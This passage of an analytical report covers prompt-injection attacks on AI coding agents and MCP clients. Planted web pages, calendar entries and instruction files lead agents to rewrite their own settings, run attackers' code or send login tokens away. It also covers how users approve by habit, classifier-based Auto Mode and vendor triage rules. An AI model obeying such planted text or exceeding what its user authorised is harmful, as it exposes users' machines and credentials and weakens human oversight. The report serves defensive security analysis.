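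OX's main post puts the total at "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances". VentureBeat says the researchers extrapolated this from the 7,000 using a ratio, but doesn't explain what the ratio compares. People then repeated the figure with more certainty than the estimate supports. OX's summary page has "200K+ exposed servers", which turns an upper limit into a lower one, and TechTalks has more than 200,000 public servers. VentureBeat, despite explaining the extrapolation, ends by saying that OX "documented 200,000 servers".

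OX also overstates who is at risk when it writes that any developer building on the kits "unknowingly inherits this exposure". If a developer types the command for a trusted server into a private settings file, strangers have no way to change it. OX's own advice to developers is more precise, warning that they expose command execution if user input reaches the configuration.

### When planted text changes the settings

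The Windsurf flaw let attackers exploit this problem through prompt injection, according to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-30615 Detail* (2026). When Windsurf processed a web page that an attacker controlled, instructions in the page could make it change the local MCP settings and register a new STDIO server. The command for that server then ran without further action by the user.

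In the agentjacking study, the agent ran the attacker's command itself, using a tool built for running commands. In the Windsurf case, the agent only had to edit a file, and the editor then ran the command to connect to what looked like a new tool server. Restricting an agent's command tool therefore doesn't stop it from running programs if it can still write to the settings file that determines which programs start. The change can also outlast the conversation, because the new entry stays in the settings until someone removes it.

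"Zero-click" here means that Windsurf didn't ask the user to approve the change. The user still had to have the agent read the page, but developers routinely send agents to web pages. OX rates the flaw critical. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30615* (2026), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it a base score of 8.0, which is rated high; critical starts at 9.0. NVD had not published its own score when the record last changed, on 27 April 2026.

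OX found the same route in Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini-CLI and GitHub Copilot, but each required at least one action from the user before the settings changed. For that reason, their makers do not count it as a vulnerability.

Similar flaws appeared in other coding tools before and after the Windsurf case. Cantina describes an earlier advisory for Cursor, in which planted text could lead the agent to add a tool server and so run code. Cursor responded by preventing the agent from writing to MCP-related files without approval. In July 2026, researchers at Intezer and Kodem Security disclosed another such flaw in Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon Web Services. Kiro read hidden instructions in a web page and rewrote its own MCP settings. Hyrax's *August 2026* (2026), which summarises the disclosure, concludes that any agent that can both read untrusted content and write to its own configuration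 has this weakness. The cases of Windsurf, Cursor and Kiro, which have three different makers, reasonably support that conclusion. Cursor's fix also shows that the maker of a client application can close this route without any change to MCP.

An attacker can also use settings other than MCP settings. In October 2026 Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an attack the company had found on a customer's computer. Someone had planted a file of instructions for coding agents in the customer's Downloads folder, meant to make OpenAI's Codex install a malicious software package. Forever's agent-monitoring product stopped the installation.

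The company's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, then tested the attacker's file on Codex. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the agent changed its own settings and ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts. Most of those attempts used a harmless substitute for the real package, which the researchers ran once, on an isolated virtual machine. The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session, in any project, would run the attacker's command.

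Weizman and Samet also wrote a separate file for Claude Code. It contained instructions to change a setting so that the user's login token, and with it access to the account, would go to a server the attacker controlled. Claude Code made the change in about half of attempts. The files and the intended harm differed between the two agents, so the rates don't show that one is nearly twice as safe as the other. Weizman and Samet did find Claude much harder to fool, and had to design a different attack for it.

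Codex ignores instruction files in untrusted folders, but a user who has already worked with it in Downloads has made that folder trusted. Forever reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads. Those customers are companies, and a company may count if only one employee does this, so the share of individual users at risk could be much lower.

The customer's case stands out in the report because most evidence in this field comes from researchers attacking their own machines. However, nobody knows how the file got onto the customer's computer. Forever showed in its own tests that a website can save such a file to the Downloads folder without the user's permission. This is a plausible explanation, but the tests don't establish that it happened here.

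Weizman and Samet argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is doing what its makers intended. That seems too generous, because the makers chose to let an agent following a file in one folder change settings that affect every later session. They could require approval for such changes and still support instruction files. Markovic notes that Claude Code normally asks a person to approve them.

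ARMO, another security company, makes a related criticism of OX. It points out that a developer's computer has many settings that can start programs, and says OX picked "the one with Anthropic's name on it". Google Cloud gives examples unrelated to MCP: opening a project, starting a debugger or rebuilding a container (a packaged environment for running software) may each run a command from the project's files. ARMO accepts that OX's research is real. Its criticism matters because making MCP stricter would not have protected the Codex users in Forever's tests if the agent could still edit other settings that run commands.

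### What Anthropic said

Reports of the disclosure often say that Anthropic called the way STDIO runs commands a secure default and held developers responsible for sanitising what they put into it. VentureBeat traced this wording to OX's account of the exchange and could attribute only the word "expected" to Anthropic on the record. Anthropic had made no separate public statement and did not answer VentureBeat's request for comment.

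OX may well have paraphrased accurately, but the difference in wording affects how to judge the reply. Behavior is "expected" if the kit works as its designers intended. Calling it "a secure default" is a stronger claim, and harder to defend for a function that will start any program it receives.

VentureBeat sets out the best case for the design in its own words. The argument is that STDIO exists to start local programs on the machine that configured it, and that anyone who can write to the settings is by definition allowed to run commands there. On this view, limiting which programs the protocol can start would either break many legitimate servers or move the danger into the programs still permitted. TechTalks adds that protocol maintainers and editor makers generally argue that a universal standard should not dictate what developers can run.

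This reasoning works well for a settings file that only its owner can change. It also accounts for most of OX's table, because an operator who puts the settings page on the internet gives strangers a power the design reserves for the machine's owner. The Windsurf flaw is a harder case. The agent had permission to write to the settings file, but the command came from a web page, so write permission no longer showed that someone trustworthy had chosen the file's contents.

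Anthropic made one change, an update to its security policy nine days after OX's first contact in January. The update advised caution with STDIO adapters, the components that connect applications to local servers. OX's researchers said the change "didn't fix anything". Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation, told VentureBeat that it was a meaningful step, though not a fix to the protocol. Both descriptions are fair, because the advice could help a developer who reads it before building a settings page, but software that already accepts commands from strangers will continue to do so.

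### The fixes OX asked for, and what has changed

OX proposed four changes, which flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists:

- Applications would start only servers defined in advance in a manifest, a fixed list, and would no longer accept free-form commands.
- The official kits would include an allowlist that blocked high-risk programs by default.
- Developers would have to switch on a clearly labelled dangerous mode before using a local server whose arguments could vary.
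- Registries would require a security manifest signed by a developer whose identity they had verified.

Bustan told TechTalks that in the dangerous mode, the kit would block arbitrary commands unless the developer passed a flag whose name made clear that the function runs arbitrary commands and should not receive user input. This is the most modest of the proposals and probably the easiest to adopt. It would warn programmers while they were writing a risky settings page and give reviewers a word to search for. It would not stop a developer from deliberately turning the mode on.

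The manifest would do more, since a visitor to a settings page could then choose only servers the operator had already approved. But it would have helped Windsurf's users only if the agent had been unable to edit the manifest. OX's own results with Flowise and Upsonic show how an allowlist can fail. The protocol maintainers mostly can't carry out the registry proposal themselves, because other organisations run most of the registries OX tested.

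A safer default in the kits would mainly benefit software that hasn't been written yet. OX claims that a single change to the kits would "instantly propagate protection" to every product that uses them, but each product would first have to adopt the new version. Developers whose products depend on free-form commands would have to rewrite them or turn the protection off. The change would still be worth making because developers have repeated this mistake so often.

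VentureBeat reported that none of the proposals for the kits had been adopted by 1 May 2026. On 20 July the website MCP Playground still described the official kit as unpatched. The Model Context Protocol project's security policy now states that the STDIO transport "is not a sandbox" and leaves deployers to isolate local servers themselves if they want to.

Individual products have changed more. LiteLLM fixed its flaw in version 1.83.7, and DocsGPT has patched its own service. OX's main post lists Bisheng as patched, but the advisory still describes all versions as affected and promises an update. Upsonic kept the feature but has warned users about it since version 0.72.0. VentureBeat described LangFlow's fix as partial and could not confirm fixes for Langchain-Chatchat or Windsurf. NVD's record for Windsurf lists version 1.9544.26 as affected but doesn't list a fixed version.

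## User approval as a safeguard, and its limits

Several makers of coding agents did not count the settings-file attack as a vulnerability, because the user had to act before it worked. MCP's safety rules also rely heavily on user approval. How much protection approval gives depends on what the application shows the user and how carefully the user reads it.

### What the user sees, and when

A client application asks for approval mainly when the user adds a tool server and when the model has written a tool call. In the second case, the application pauses to show the tool's name and some or all of its parameters. Coding agents ask in the same way before they run a command or change a file.

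How strictly the Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires user approval for tool calls depends on which of its documents a developer reads. The specification requires applications to obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, but only recommends that users understand what the tool does. The separate guidance on tools only recommends that a person be able to refuse a call, as IntuitionLabs' *MCP Server Permissions Architecture* (2026) points out. The Model Context Protocol (2025) principles are stricter about access to data, which users must "explicitly consent to and understand".

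The rules for adding a local server are more exact. Some applications offer one-click installation, in which a button fills in the server's command for the user. Before running that command, the application must do four things under the Model Context Protocol security guidance:

- show the exact command, including all its arguments, with nothing cut off
- warn that the command will run code on the user's computer and could be dangerous
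- wait until the user has expressly agreed
- let the user cancel.

Other measures are recommended but not required, including highlighting risky commands (such as those that delete files or ask for administrator rights), warning about access to sensitive folders, and running the server in a sandbox. Every mandatory measure works only if the user reads the dialog and judges it correctly, whereas a sandbox would still help someone who clicked without reading.

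Even a careful reader may not learn much from the dialog, because the command often names a package to download and run without showing what the package contains. The four requirements also apply only to one-click installation, so as worded they would not have covered Windsurf, where the agent edited the settings file itself.

### Seven client applications compared

Applications differ widely in what they show the user. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) tested seven of them in November 2025. The researchers built a hostile tool server with instructions hidden in its tool descriptions, connected each application to it, and made a harmless request, such as adding two numbers. The four attacks tried to read sensitive files, log the user's activity, create a link with a disguised destination, and download and run a script.

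They rated a result "safe" if something prevented the attack, "partial" if the attack ran with warnings or limits, and "unsafe" if it finished undetected. They also rated what each application showed its user.

| Client application | Parameters visible | Warns of risks | Sandbox | Safe / partial / unsafe results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Partial | Yes | Unknown | 3 / 1 / 0 |
| Claude Code | Partial | Partial | Possible | 3 / 1 / 0 |
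| Cline | High | Yes | No | 3 / 0 / 1 |
| Continue | Partial | Partial | No | 3 / 1 / 0 |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Partial | Possible | 3 / 1 / 0 |
| Langflow | Low | Partial | No | 1 / 3 / 0 |
| Cursor | Low | No | Possible | 0 / 0 / 4 |

The sandbox ratings come from documentation because the researchers did not have time to test sandboxing. A rating of "Possible" means that a sandbox came only with a paid business version or that product descriptions implied one.

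Cursor's result in the file-reading test shows most clearly how approval can fail. The user approved what looked like a request to add two numbers, but the model also passed the contents of private files to the server in an extra parameter that the user did not see. The user therefore had no way of knowing what the approval covered.

Cline received the only "high" rating for showing parameters, but that rating may be too high. A companion paper, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), notes that users of Cline and Claude Desktop had to scroll sideways to read full values. Under the researchers' own definitions, Cline should therefore have received a "partial". If so, none of the seven applications showed all parameters in full without scrolling.

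The companion paper also concludes that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but the experiment can't establish this because the model varied too. Cursor ran several models on its default setting, and Langflow ran an older Claude model. The three applications that used only Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Continue) had identical totals. Many of the safe results came from the model refusing to cooperate, so the approval screen often contributed little to them. The paper also gives one rating per attack rather than a success rate over repeated attempts, and the products have changed since.

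### Approving by habit

Even an approval screen that showed everything would protect users only if they read it. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, and a careful user would have approved them too, so these rates don't prove carelessness.

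An experiment in the August article is better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

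Anthropic was arguing for fewer approval prompts when it published this result, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code. But the testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Low stakes can't easily explain that decline, because the stakes had not changed.

Developers describe their own behaviour more favourably. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that careful review defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something."

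The same drift appears when people review agents' finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews of agent-submitted code. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over that period. Some of the change may be earned trust, if reviewers found that the agents' code was usually good. Checking less closely would then be a sensible way to save time when the concern is ordinary mistakes, but it leaves reviewers less prepared for an attack.

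Uninformative prompts make the habit worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and file systems and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that prompts of this kind, which show a raw command on a single line, are the most common in products on the market.

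### When a tool changes after approval

A tool's publisher can change it after users approve it, as in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration. Client applications have had related flaws. Huang and colleagues describe one in Cursor, known as MCPoison, that let a poisoned server configuration keep running an attacker's code after the user had approved it once. Another, in Gemini CLI, let an attacker substitute a harmful command for a harmless one the user had put on a list of permitted commands. Google fixed this in version 0.1.14.

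Stored consent causes a similar problem with remote services. Some tool servers act as a go-between for another company's service, which remembers that the user has agreed to the connection and skips the consent screen next time. An attacker can register a new client application with the go-between and send the user a link. If the user clicks it, the attacker may receive access without the user seeing a consent screen. The Model Context Protocol guidance requires the go-between to record which applications each user has approved and to show a consent page that names the application, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the access.

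Huang and colleagues propose that publishers sign each version of a tool description and that applications keep the description fixed until the user registers the tool again. A signature would confirm who wrote a new description, but a dishonest publisher could sign a harmful one. Keeping the description fixed would have caught the change in the WhatsApp demonstration. It would not catch a remote server that changes what the tool does without changing the description, because that code runs on the provider's computers. Every legitimate update to a description would also produce another approval request, and users already approve most of these requests.

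### Modes that ask less often

Many users have already reduced the number of approval prompts themselves. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any program.

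Auto Mode is Anthropic's alternative, and on 14 August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had pinned a different default kept it. According to Anthropic, the agent in this mode can read files and edit those in the project folder without further review. For most other actions, including shell commands, a second model classifies whether the user authorised them. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results, so text planted in a web page or an error report can't reach it directly. A separate filter scans the tool results and warns the agent about anything that looks like an injection. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the application goes back to asking the user.

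Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this design. The company ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in Auto Mode. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code in Auto Mode to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*). Anthropic told him the behaviour was working as designed.

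These results can both be right, because Trajectory Labs used a fixed set of attacks tuned to an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, while Rehberger aimed his at Opus 5 in Auto Mode. A perfect score against a fixed set is poor evidence of how a product will fare against an attacker who designs attacks for it. However, 80% is Rehberger's highest rate, so his attack may have worked less often in other runs.

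Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in Auto Mode. However, users chose their own mode and may prefer manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic itself recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

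### Does consent make the user responsible?

Whatever a click means in law, it is fair to hold users responsible for approving an action only if they could have known what they were approving. In the agentjacking study, a developer asked to approve the recommended command would have needed to know that the advice came from a stranger's crash report rather than from Sentry, that the package would run the stranger's code, and that this code would have access to the developer's files and credentials.

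The approval screen could have shown that the command came just after the client application fetched outside text, and what privileges the command would have. The application has both pieces of information, although it can't prove that the text caused the command. The contents of the package are harder to show, because neither the user nor the application can infer them from its name. The developer could have refused out of general suspicion, or stopped to inspect the package, but could not have made an informed choice from the command alone.

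The developer's usual way of judging requests would not have helped much either. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.3% of respondents said they were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task. That test is sensible for an agent that has strayed from its task, but advice planted in an error report passes it, because running a diagnostic program fits the task of fixing an error.

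Consent therefore shifts little responsibility to the user when the application's maker had relevant information and didn't show it. It shifts more when the effect was clear, as when a user approves the deletion of a named file, or when the user knowingly turned the checks off. Consent is harder to rely on in Auto Mode because users never approve the particular action. At most, they have accepted the mode, and many will be using it only because it is the default.

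Approval still has an advantage over automated checks, because only the user knows what the user wants. A sandbox can keep an agent inside a project folder but can't determine whether the user wanted a file there deleted. Classifiers can also misjudge what the user has authorised. In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For instance, a request to tidy up some proposed changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

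Users can't easily state their wishes in advance either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) compared rules that users wrote beforehand with approval of each action and with automated review. The 113 participants, who supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, set most of their rules to "ask". The rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Even when asked, participants explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

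The experiment with 1,053 testers leaves open whether a classifier can replace the user's judgement, because its commands were clearly dangerous whatever the user's aims. The testers did badly at spotting these commands, and caught only six that the classifier missed. Users seem to exercise more judgement when the question is about their aims. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users probably rejected many of these plans because of how the work would be done rather than for security reasons, and a classifier can't make that decision for them.

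## How vendors decide whether a report is a bug or intended behaviour

In February 2026 Anthropic declined to fix the behaviour behind an attack in which a calendar entry led Claude to run a stranger's program on the user's computer. The attack could take over the whole computer, but it got no CVE. Three months later Microsoft published CVEs for three flaws in its Copilot assistant that could leak data. Triage, the sorting of such reports, depends not only on the size of the harm but also on which attacks the vendor has committed to stopping, who is harmed, what the user had permitted, whose code is at fault and whether anyone can fix it.

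### The LayerX report on Claude Desktop Extensions

The rejected report concerned Claude Desktop Extensions, local tool servers that users of Anthropic's desktop application can install with one click from the company's marketplace. They resemble Chrome browser extensions, but they run with full privileges and without the sandbox that Chrome uses, according to LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*.

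LayerX, which sells browser security, connected Claude to Google Calendar and to Desktop Commander, an extension that can run commands on the computer. It then created a calendar entry with an ordinary title and visible, undisguised instructions to fetch and run some code. When the researchers asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it", Claude fetched and ran the code. A human assistant would probably have taken the request to mean sorting out the schedule. A real attacker would need only a way to put an entry in the victim's calendar, and an invitation might be enough.

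LayerX said the flaw affected more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions but did not explain how it counted either. The attack needs two connections in the same application, one that brings in text from outsiders and one that can run commands, and LayerX did not estimate how many users have both. It seems to have counted all 50 extensions because they all run without a sandbox. An extension that only reads notes has the operating system's permission to do more, but it gives the model no function for running commands, so planted text could not use it to run them unless the extension's code also contained a mistake.

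Koi Security found command injection flaws in three official extensions, for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes, and scored them 8.9, according to BeyondMachines' *Command Injection Vulnerabilities Reported in Claude Desktop Extensions Enabling Remote Code Execution*. A publisher can fix flaws like these in the extension's own code, but LayerX's attack didn't need one.

Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that the severity score of 10 came from LayerX's own principal security researcher, Roy Paz. He used versions 3.0 and 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public formula that anyone can apply. A score of 10 requires an attack that needs nothing from the victim, but here the user had to ask Claude to act on the calendar. Accounting for that would lower the version 3 score only to 9.6. Under version 4.0,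 the scorer also assumes that the product is already set up in whatever way makes the attack possible, so permissions the user granted beforehand don't reduce the score.

Anthropic based its reply on those permissions. It told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". It described Claude Desktop's MCP integration as a local development tool that works within the user's own environment, where users choose which servers to run and what to let them do. A spokesperson then told Infosecurity Magazine that the attack works only if the user has intentionally installed these tools and "granted permission to run them without prompts", and advised users to be as careful with MCP servers as with other third-party software.

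LayerX describes the attack as needing no confirmation and happening without the user's consent. If Anthropic is right about the prompts, LayerX left out the important fact that the user must first have waived confirmation. But Anthropic's reasons concern the choice of tools, not the source of the instructions. Letting Desktop Commander run commands at Claude's request is different from letting anyone who can write in the calendar choose those commands. The comparison with third-party software is also imprecise, because both extensions may be legitimate and work as their publishers promised.

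### Which boundaries vendors defend

Whether an attack crossed a trust boundary depends on where the vendor drew that boundary. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project accepts reports of flaws in the specification and the official software kits, such as those that let an attacker bypass a login, obtain leaked access tokens or reach another customer's data. Its *Security Policy* also refers researchers to a list of intentional behaviours that the maintainers do not treat as vulnerabilities.

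One of the most common of these cases involves the STDIO transport. The kits do not protect the client application and a local tool server from each other, which is why the maintainers warn in their policy that the transport "is not a sandbox". They reason that a malicious server can already run code on the machine, and a malicious client application already controls the server's process. If a researcher shows only that one can crash or stall the other, the maintainers treat the report as an ordinary bug. They treat it as a security issue if the same code is reachable over a remote transport or if the flaw lets a program escape from a sandbox.

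This reasoning holds for two programs that the same person chose to run, but not for a case like Windsurf's, where a web page determined the server. The maker of the client application controls how the server is selected and has its own rules about which reports to accept.

Microsoft mainly considers whether an attack lets one user reach another user's data or act on their behalf. The company has long published a "bug bar", a table that its security team uses to rate reports. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (August 2023) extended the table to AI. In the current table, prompt injection is critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the victim has to click something, the rating drops to "important". Microsoft does not count getting a service to reveal its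 system prompt, the standing instructions from its maker, as a vulnerability.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, instead judges reports by what an agent or an access token should be able to reach. Its coding agent works on one repository at a time, and GitHub considers it intended behaviour that a stranger's text can influence what the agent does inside that repository. To establish a bug, a researcher has to show that the agent can reach a repository, secret or network resource outside its assignment, or that its changes can be merged without the required review.

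GitHub's rules are harder to apply to its MCP server. In general, GitHub may reward a prompt injection that exposes data across repositories. For the MCP server, however, the researcher must show that the server returned data or took an action that the user's token should not allow. Suppose a user's token covers both a public and a private repository, and text in the public one leads an agent to copy data out of the private one. A report of this would seem to qualify under the general rule, because data crossed between repositories, but not under the MCP server's rule, because the server returned nothing that the token should not reach.

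### Harm to someone other than the reporter

Researchers usually test an attack on their own accounts, so a vendor has to determine whether it would work on anyone else. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on users other than the attacker. It also excludes leaks of the system prompt and cases where the model's output only looks like the result of running code.

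John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, reported four issues in Microsoft's Copilot, including a way around its file upload limits and a way to run commands in its isolated Linux environment. According to TecnetOne, Microsoft replied that none of them crossed a defined security boundary, that the impact stayed within the user's own session, and that Russell had gained no unauthorised data or privileges. Russell countered that Claude rejects the same inputs, so Microsoft could not blame a limitation common to all language models.

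Both arguments can be right, because they answer different questions. Claude's behaviour suggests that Microsoft could have checked its inputs more strictly, but it doesn't show that anyone except Russell would have been affected, which was Microsoft's reason for rejecting the reports. Russell's strongest argument concerns the upload restriction, since a company may rely on one that doesn't work, but somebody would still have to show what an attacker could gain by getting past it.

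Google's rules on prompt injection appear contradictory in press coverage. When the company launched a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025, SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that prompt injections were out of scope. *Google*, an account of the same launch by the German technology site heise, lists prompt injections as qualifying bugs if the victim cannot see them and they change the state of the victim's account.

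The two accounts are consistent if Google judges an attack by its effect rather than its technique. Google treats getting a model to produce unwanted text as a content problem, which users should report through the product. It rewards reports of attacks that change a victim's data or leak it without approval, whatever technique the attacker used. GitHub's general rule has a similar result, because it excludes reports that show only that outside text influenced Copilot's output.

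In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a "safety" bounty for issues that pose a real risk of abuse, even if they do not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. The programme covers MCP and explicitly includes attacks in which a third party's text takes over a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. It excludes jailbreaks, in which users persuade a model to break its own rules.

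OpenAI also requires that the hijacking work at least half the time. This keeps its staff from investigating results that nobody can repeat, but attacks that succeed far less often can still be dangerous.

### What the user had allowed

The LayerX case depended on permission, and several vendors have written the same idea into their rules. GitHub tells researchers, "Copilot proposes; you decide." If a user accepts a change that resulted from planted text, GitHub treats the result as the user's decision. A report qualifies if Copilot applied the change without the confirmation the step normally requires. Microsoft's Copilot bounty likewise excludes vulnerabilities that depend on the user's configuration or on extensive or unlikely actions by the user.

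These rules rely heavily on user approval. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, most people approved a plainly dangerous command, so a confirmation step often fails to stop an attack even when it works as designed. For triage, however, a missing confirmation is easier to prove than a careless approval, because a researcher can show that the prompt never appeared, while it is hard to show that a user did not understand it.

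Google applied this distinction to Antigravity, its code editor with a built-in agent. It marked one researcher's report of data theft through planted text as intended behaviour, according to Simon Willison's blog. Google had put data theft and code execution through the editor's browser agent on a public list of known issues, which made them ineligible for rewards. But the list asked researchers to file a report if code ran while the user had automatic execution turned off, according to *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (2026).

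Pillar Security found such a case in Antigravity, which has a Secure Mode that is supposed to keep the agent from running code without permission. One kind of tool call never went through Secure Mode's checks, so planted text could lead to code execution even for users who had chosen the strictest setting. CyberScoop reports that Pillar told Google on 6 January 2026, and that Google patched the flaw on 28 February and paid a bounty. The attacker's route and the harm were much like those on the list of known issues. The difference was that Google had offered users a setting meant to prevent this.

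Judging reports by what the product promised gives researchers a clear test, but it can favour vendors that promise less. If a vendor offers a strict mode, researchers can show that it doesn't work as promised. A product without a strict mode may be less safe and still have fewer recognised vulnerabilities, because its vendor made no such promise.

### Whose component it is, and whether a fix exists

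Many reports fail because they reach the wrong organisation or concern software that the vendor does not support. GitHub redirects reports of flaws in the Copilot chat extension for Visual Studio Code to Microsoft, which maintains it. Microsoft redirects reports of flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. A prompt injection may pass through a model, an editor and a tool server from three companies, and each company can correctly say that the faulty part belongs to someone else.

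The MCP project's reference servers, which include the Git server with the three flaws that Cyata found, have their own policy, which has narrowed over time. At one stage Anthropic accepted validated reports about these servers through its programme on HackerOne, a platform that handles vulnerability reports. Another version, Anthropic's *Security Policy*, stated that flaws in the servers earned no bounty. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* for the servers now describes the repository as "not eligible for security vulnerability reporting". The reason given in these last two versions is that the servers are teaching examples, not finished products.

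The current policy, read literally, would reject the report that led to three CVEs and two rounds of fixes. The maintainers have a point about finished products, since a company that runs example code for real customers takes an avoidable risk. But a mistake in an example can spread further than a mistake in a product, and the programmers who copied the example depend on someone to announce the mistake.

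A vendor also has to decide whether it can ship a fix. Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, which is a loophole that requires a fix, from an "abuse risk", which is often inherent in a useful feature that needs protection against misuse. OpenAI may reward reports outside its listed categories if they show a direct path to harm and a discrete remedy. Microsoft may refuse to pay for an attack pattern while it investigates a broad mitigation.

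This is a sensible way to decide where engineers should spend their time, but an attack can do harm even when no small patch would stop it. Sentry, for example, had no reliable way to filter out planted error reports, and its customers' agents could still act on them.

### Three reports put through the same questions

LayerX and Cyata reported similar risks to users. In both cases, text that an agent read could lead to code execution on the user's computer. Microsoft's three Copilot flaws are a useful contrast because Microsoft ran the whole service.

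VPNCentral's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaws That Could Expose Sensitive Data* covers three vulnerabilities that Microsoft published on 7 May 2026. CVE-2026-26129 and CVE-2026-26164 affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, and CVE-2026-33111 affected Copilot Chat in the Edge browser. All three could expose sensitive information to an attacker who had no account, without any action from the user. Microsoft rated them critical, although their CVSS score of 7.5 is only "high". The published descriptions attribute the flaws to improper handling of special characters or commands. They don't establish whether an attack would involve planting text for the model to read, so the flaws may not all be prompt injections.

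| Question | LayerX report | MCP Git server flaws | Copilot CVEs, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the attack cross a stated boundary? | Not one that Anthropic recognises | Yes, tool calls could escape the permitted repository | Yes, outsiders could obtain users' data |
| Could it harm someone else? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Had the user permitted the action? | Yes, in advance, according to Anthropic | No | No |
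| Did the vendor cover the component? | Anthropic likened the servers to third-party software | The maintainers fixed it, but the policy now excludes it | Yes, it was Microsoft's own service |
| Was there a fix to ship? | Only a change to how Claude combines tools or asks for approval | Yes, the missing checks | Yes, on Microsoft's servers |
| Result | No CVE, and no fix when LayerX published | Three CVEs and updated versions | Three CVEs, with nothing for customers to install |

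The answer to the question about harm is the same in all three columns, so it cannot explain the different results. The difference is that the Git server failed to enforce one of its own limits. Claude Desktop had no rule against passing calendar text to a tool that runs commands, so LayerX could not show that it had broken one. LayerX considers the missing rule a vulnerability, while Anthropic attributes the behaviour to a user giving a powerful tool permission to run unattended.

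Another company might have decided differently. Microsoft's severity table rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets a stranger perform privileged actions as the user without a click, although the exclusion for user configuration could still make the report ineligible for a Copilot bounty. GitHub would ask whether the product had skipped a required confirmation, and would probably reject the report if the user had waived it. Google's treatment of Antigravity suggests that it would take a similar view. OpenAI's safety programme seems the most likely to accept such a report, provided the attack worked at least half the time, because it lists third-party hijacking as a problem in itself and states no exception for tools that the user had approved in advance.

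The vendors therefore agree more than their wording suggests about attacks that bypass a working safeguard, but they disagree about attacks on users who had switched the safeguard off or never had one. Anthropic has since taken the same position on Rehberger's attack on Claude Code, although users may never have chosen Auto Mode.

### What a ruling changes

In the MCP project, researchers report a flaw by filing a private advisory on GitHub. If the maintainers accept the report, they check whether the official kits for other programming languages have the same flaw. They try to release the fixes and advisories together, so that publishing one doesn't expose users of the other kits. GitHub issues the CVE numbers as part of this process. If the maintainers rule that the behaviour is intentional, they don't check the other kits or release a fix or advisory, and GitHub doesn't issue a CVE number.

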